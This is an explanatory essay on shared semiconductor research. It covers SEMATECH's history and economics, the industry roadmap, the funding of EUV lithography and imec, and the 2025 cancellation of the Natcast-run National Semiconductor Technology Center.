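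In 1987 fourteen American companies, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, founded the research consortium SEMATECH. Irwin and Klenow describe how it worked in *High-tech R&D subsidies* (1996). The Defense Department paid about half of SEMATECH's $200 million annual budget. Each member contributed 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. Members also lent it about 220 engineers, who spent six months to two and a half years at its site in Austin, Texas. Foreign-owned firms could not join.

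SEMATECH's founders planned two production lines, but some members wanted the next generation of technology and others wanted joint research on manufacturing. They also found that they could do little to improve mass production without running a full-scale factory. Moore says the consortium made little progress at first, despite spending heavily on the lines.

SEMATECH then turned to the companies that made process tools, the machines used to manufacture chips. Many of these were small firms with a single product, and they often failed when demand for that product ended. It helped them make their machines more reliable and tested new machines on behalf of all its members. Its spending on projects with tool makers rose from under $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million in 1991, more than half its budget. Three members had left by early 1993, complaining that SEMATECH was giving grants to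 tool makers instead of developing more advanced manufacturing processes.

The change also made it harder to keep the benefits within the group. At first, tool makers had to wait a year before selling machines developed with SEMATECH's help to non-members. Tool makers and non-members objected strongly, and SEMATECH suspended the rule in 1991. Members could still get new machines six to nine months early.

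### More research or less repetition?

Irwin and Klenow considered two ways the consortium might have affected its members' research. Under the "commitment" hypothesis, members promised each other to pay for research that each would have neglected on its own because rivals would benefit from it, so total spending should rise. Under the "sharing" hypothesis, members stopped duplicating each other's work, so spending should fall. For example, if fourteen firms each spend $10 million testing the same machine, a single joint test costing $20 million would give them the same knowledge and save $120 million.

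Shared research could save a member money even if it was not very useful to any one firm. In Irwin and Klenow's simplest case, fourteen equal firms each contribute 1% of sales and the government doubles the total. Each member can then use research worth 28% of its own annual sales. If every dollar of that research replaces only 10 cents of a member's own, the member can cut its research spending by 2.8% of sales. After subtracting its 1% contribution, it saves 1.8% of sales.

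They compared members with non-members using the accounts of 71 American chip firms from 1970 to 1993, allowing for firms' ages, lasting differences between firms, and changes that affected the whole industry. Membership was associated with a fall in research spending equal to between 1 and 1.8% of sales. In 1991 that meant about $300 million less research spending, or 9% of the total for all the firms in their sample.

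This supports the sharing hypothesis, but the sample included only six of the fourteen original members, and firms had chosen whether to join. The comparison also measures only the difference between members and outsiders, which could reflect outsiders spending more because of SEMATECH, for instance to keep up. When Irwin and Klenow asked the members, only five replied. Three said the consortium had not changed their total spending, and two said it had let them spend less.

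SEMATECH may have succeeded even though its members spent less on research. They spent $300 million less and the government added about $100 million, so on these figures total research spending fell by about $200 million a year. If the cuts removed only duplicated work, members would have learned as much as before, and chips would have improved at the same rate for less money. Chips would have improved faster only if members had put some of the savings into research they would otherwise not have done.

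Flamm and Wang (2003), in *SEMATECH Revisited*, also argue that falling research spending does not rule out the commitment hypothesis, because either commitment or sharing could cause the fall. When little knowledge leaks, a firm's research mainly helps it take customers from its rivals. Firms that set their research budgets together may then spend less, because each no longer has to keep up with the others.

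Irwin and Klenow argued that sharing gives no reason for a subsidy, because firms would share research anyway to save money. Flamm and Wang also reject this view, citing Arrow's point that an inventor may collect only part of an invention's value even when nobody can copy it. Buyers of the cheaper plough, for example, kept some of the gain even under a perfect patent. Firms may therefore do too little research whether or not they share it.

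Other evidence suggests that the consortium was useful. Flamm and Wang describe a study in which John Horrigan examined how share prices reacted when SEMATECH announced technical results. Members that made both chips and computers gained, companies that made only chips gained little, and non-members appeared to benefit too. The federal subsidy ended in 1996, after totaling about $850 million, and members then contributed more than before. Intel believed that its contributions of about $17 million a year had saved it $200 million to $300 million through better manufacturing.

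American firms also regained much of their lost market share, but it is unclear how much SEMATECH contributed. Over the same years, the dollar fell, a trade agreement limited Japanese competition, and demand shifted from memory chips towards microprocessors, where American firms were strong. Irwin and Klenow found no clear effect on members' productivity. The best-supported conclusion is that SEMATECH made research cheaper for its members.

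### A shared timetable

The consortium also helped the industry plan together. A new generation of chips needs new lithography machines, masks, light-sensitive coatings and inspection tools at about the same time, and a company that finishes one early can't sell much of it until the others are ready. In the early 1990s the Semiconductor Industry Association began publishing a national technology roadmap. Committees of engineers listed what each kind of equipment would have to do by a given year, and later editions marked in red the requirements that nobody yet knew how to meet. The roadmap became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors at the end of the decade.

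Companies soon got ahead of the timetable. In the 1994 edition, chips with 180-nanometre features were due in 2001 and chips with 130-nanometre features in 2004, but leading firms made them in 1999 and 2001. The interval between generations fell from about three years to about two. In 1992, SEMATECH had adopted a plan to shorten this interval. The published dates may also have pushed companies to go faster, because each knew its rivals' plans and tried to get there first.

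This is some of the best evidence that cooperation changed the pace of improvement and not only its cost. But competition between microprocessor makers was also growing, and companies were spending more on research. The faster pace didn't last. Intel's 10-nanometre process reached volume production in 2019, about three years late, and its problems began while the industry was still publishing the roadmap. Although planning together could stop companies from waiting for each other, it couldn't solve the technical problems marked in red on the roadmap.

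A shared timetable can also be wrong for everyone at once. In the 1990s chip makers wanted to move from wafers 200 millimetres across to ones 300 millimetres across, which have 2.25 times the area. Moore said they had to move in "lock step", because tool makers could not afford to develop new machines for both sizes. SEMATECH coordinated the change, but tool makers complained that it had started too early. They had paid to develop the new machines before chip makers were ready to buy them.

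### Who paid for extreme ultraviolet lithography?

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints finer patterns by using light of a much shorter wavelength, was too expensive and uncertain for one company to develop alone. In the United States, three government laboratories, Lawrence Livermore, Sandia and Lawrence Berkeley, did much of the early work. When the federal government cut their funding for it in 1996, Intel organised a group of chip makers to replace the money. The group's joint company, EUV LLC, paid the laboratories about $250 million over the next several years.

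The American chip makers wanted a supplier to turn the research into machines they could buy. The government allowed the Dutch company ASML to take part, on conditions meant to keep some of the work in America, but excluded the Japanese company Nikon. ASML bought the main remaining American maker of lithography machines in 2001 and is now the only company that sells EUV machines. American taxpayers and chip makers paid for much of the early research, but most of the business that grew from it is in the Netherlands.

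In 2012, when the work was running late, customers paid for it again. Intel, TSMC and Samsung agreed to give ASML €1.38 billion for research over five years, and bought 23% of its shares. ASML would sell the resulting machines to every chip maker, including those that had contributed nothing. The three were such large buyers that getting the machines sooner was worth the cost, even if rivals got them too. Their money also went towards machines for 450-millimetre wafers, which the industry later abandoned.

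Joint funding probably sped up progress in chip making, though nobody can say by how many years. ASML says it spent more than €6 billion of its own on EUV research, and it would have had less reason to do so if its largest customers had not also committed to the technology. Without EUV, chip makers would have had to keep adding masks.

### imec

The machines also needed new coatings and masks, which companies had to test on real equipment. In 2006 ASML installed one of its first two prototypes in Albany, New York, and the other at imec, a research centre in Leuven, Belgium. Chip makers, tool makers and chemical companies pay to join research programmes at imec and send engineers to work there. They share general results but keep the details of their own products private. Coating makers could therefore test their materials on an EUV machine years before any factory used one.

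*Trump Administration Overhauls CHIPS R&D Plans* (Zhang, 2025) reports that imec began in 1984 with only government money, but by 2024 received 75% of its budget from industry. It now has thousands of employees and spends about a billion dollars a year. Companies evidently find it useful, since they could stop paying. Their payments don't show whether imec has made chips improve faster, because companies might join just to avoid the cost of a private laboratory.

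### The National Semiconductor Technology Center

The American government tried to create something similar after Congress passed the CHIPS Act in 2022. The law provided $39 billion for factories and equipment, and $11 billion for research. Part of the research money was for a National Semiconductor Technology Center, where companies and universities could share expensive equipment. The Commerce Department awarded $7.4 billion to a new non-profit, Natcast, to run it.

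GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, says that Natcast signed up 200 companies and academic institutions and planned three shared facilities. Natcast committed $825 million to the one in Albany, where members would have been able to use EUV machines. In August 2025 the Commerce Department cancelled the whole award. Natcast dismissed its staff and closed the following month. The government recovered most of the money it had paid out, but lost $64.1 million on costs such as leases.

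The Department of Commerce said that the previous administration had created Natcast illegally. The Justice Department agreed that setting up a corporation to act as a government agency required a law specifically authorizing it, though Zhang reports that the Justice Department had earlier informally suggested the plan was lawful. In the Department of Commerce's *Natcast CEO Letter* (2025), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also objected that the agreement left his department no discretion over payments. Natcast's founders had partly intended this, because they wanted to keep yearly changes in government funding from disrupting research that might take decades.

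In April 2026 the department published a new charter under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), one of its agencies, would run the centre. GAO found that the plan lacked detail. As of May, officials had not approached the Defense or Energy Departments, although the law required both to be involved. By July the government had cancelled awards worth $7.8 billion of the $11 billion set aside for research and had spent only about 5% of the total.

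Most of the new money has gone to individual companies, often in return for shares. By mid-July the department had awarded $900 million to three firms, including $150 million to xLight for a new kind of EUV light source powered by a particle accelerator. In October it signed letters of intent for up to $389 million more with four companies, and would take a non-voting stake in each, according to ExecutiveGov's *Commerce Plans $389M CHIPS R&D Awards for Power Chips*. In November it finalised an award of up to $100 million for a quantum computing company, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with Atom Computing* (2026).

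These investments could still produce knowledge that helps other firms. A better light source, for example, could help every chip maker that uses EUV. But a government that expects a return on its shares has reason to choose research whose profits the company can keep, which is the research private investors already have the most reason to fund.

Some shared research has survived. NIST has continued 64 of its own measurement and materials projects and offers their data to companies online. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Backs Pilot on Chip Lithography & Metrology Research* reports that two national laboratories and the Albany centre have begun a programme to give chip makers easier access to their equipment, partly for research on problems that rivals share. New York State and its industrial partners are adding a newer EUV machine at Albany without Natcast.

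The cancelled centre would probably have had a small effect on the worldwide pace of chip improvement. Spread over five years, $7.4 billion is about $1.5 billion a year, while American chip companies spend roughly $60 billion a year on research. That would have raised their combined effort by about 2.5%. By the rule used earlier for a permanent increase in effort, chips would eventually have been about four months ahead of where they would otherwise have been:

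lead in years = ln 1.025 ÷ 0.07 ≈ 0.35

If each shared dollar had been as productive as four ordinary ones, the lead would have been about 16 months. Either lead would have taken decades to build up and would have required the centre's funding to continue and grow along with the industry's.

The centre could have made more difference to where the research takes place. A former Commerce Department official told Zhang that the shared research at imec was "wonderful, except it's not in the U.S." American companies pay to join imec, so they can use many of its results. But young engineers in Albany or Arizona would have less chance to train on its machines, and tool makers near them would be less likely to get the first orders.
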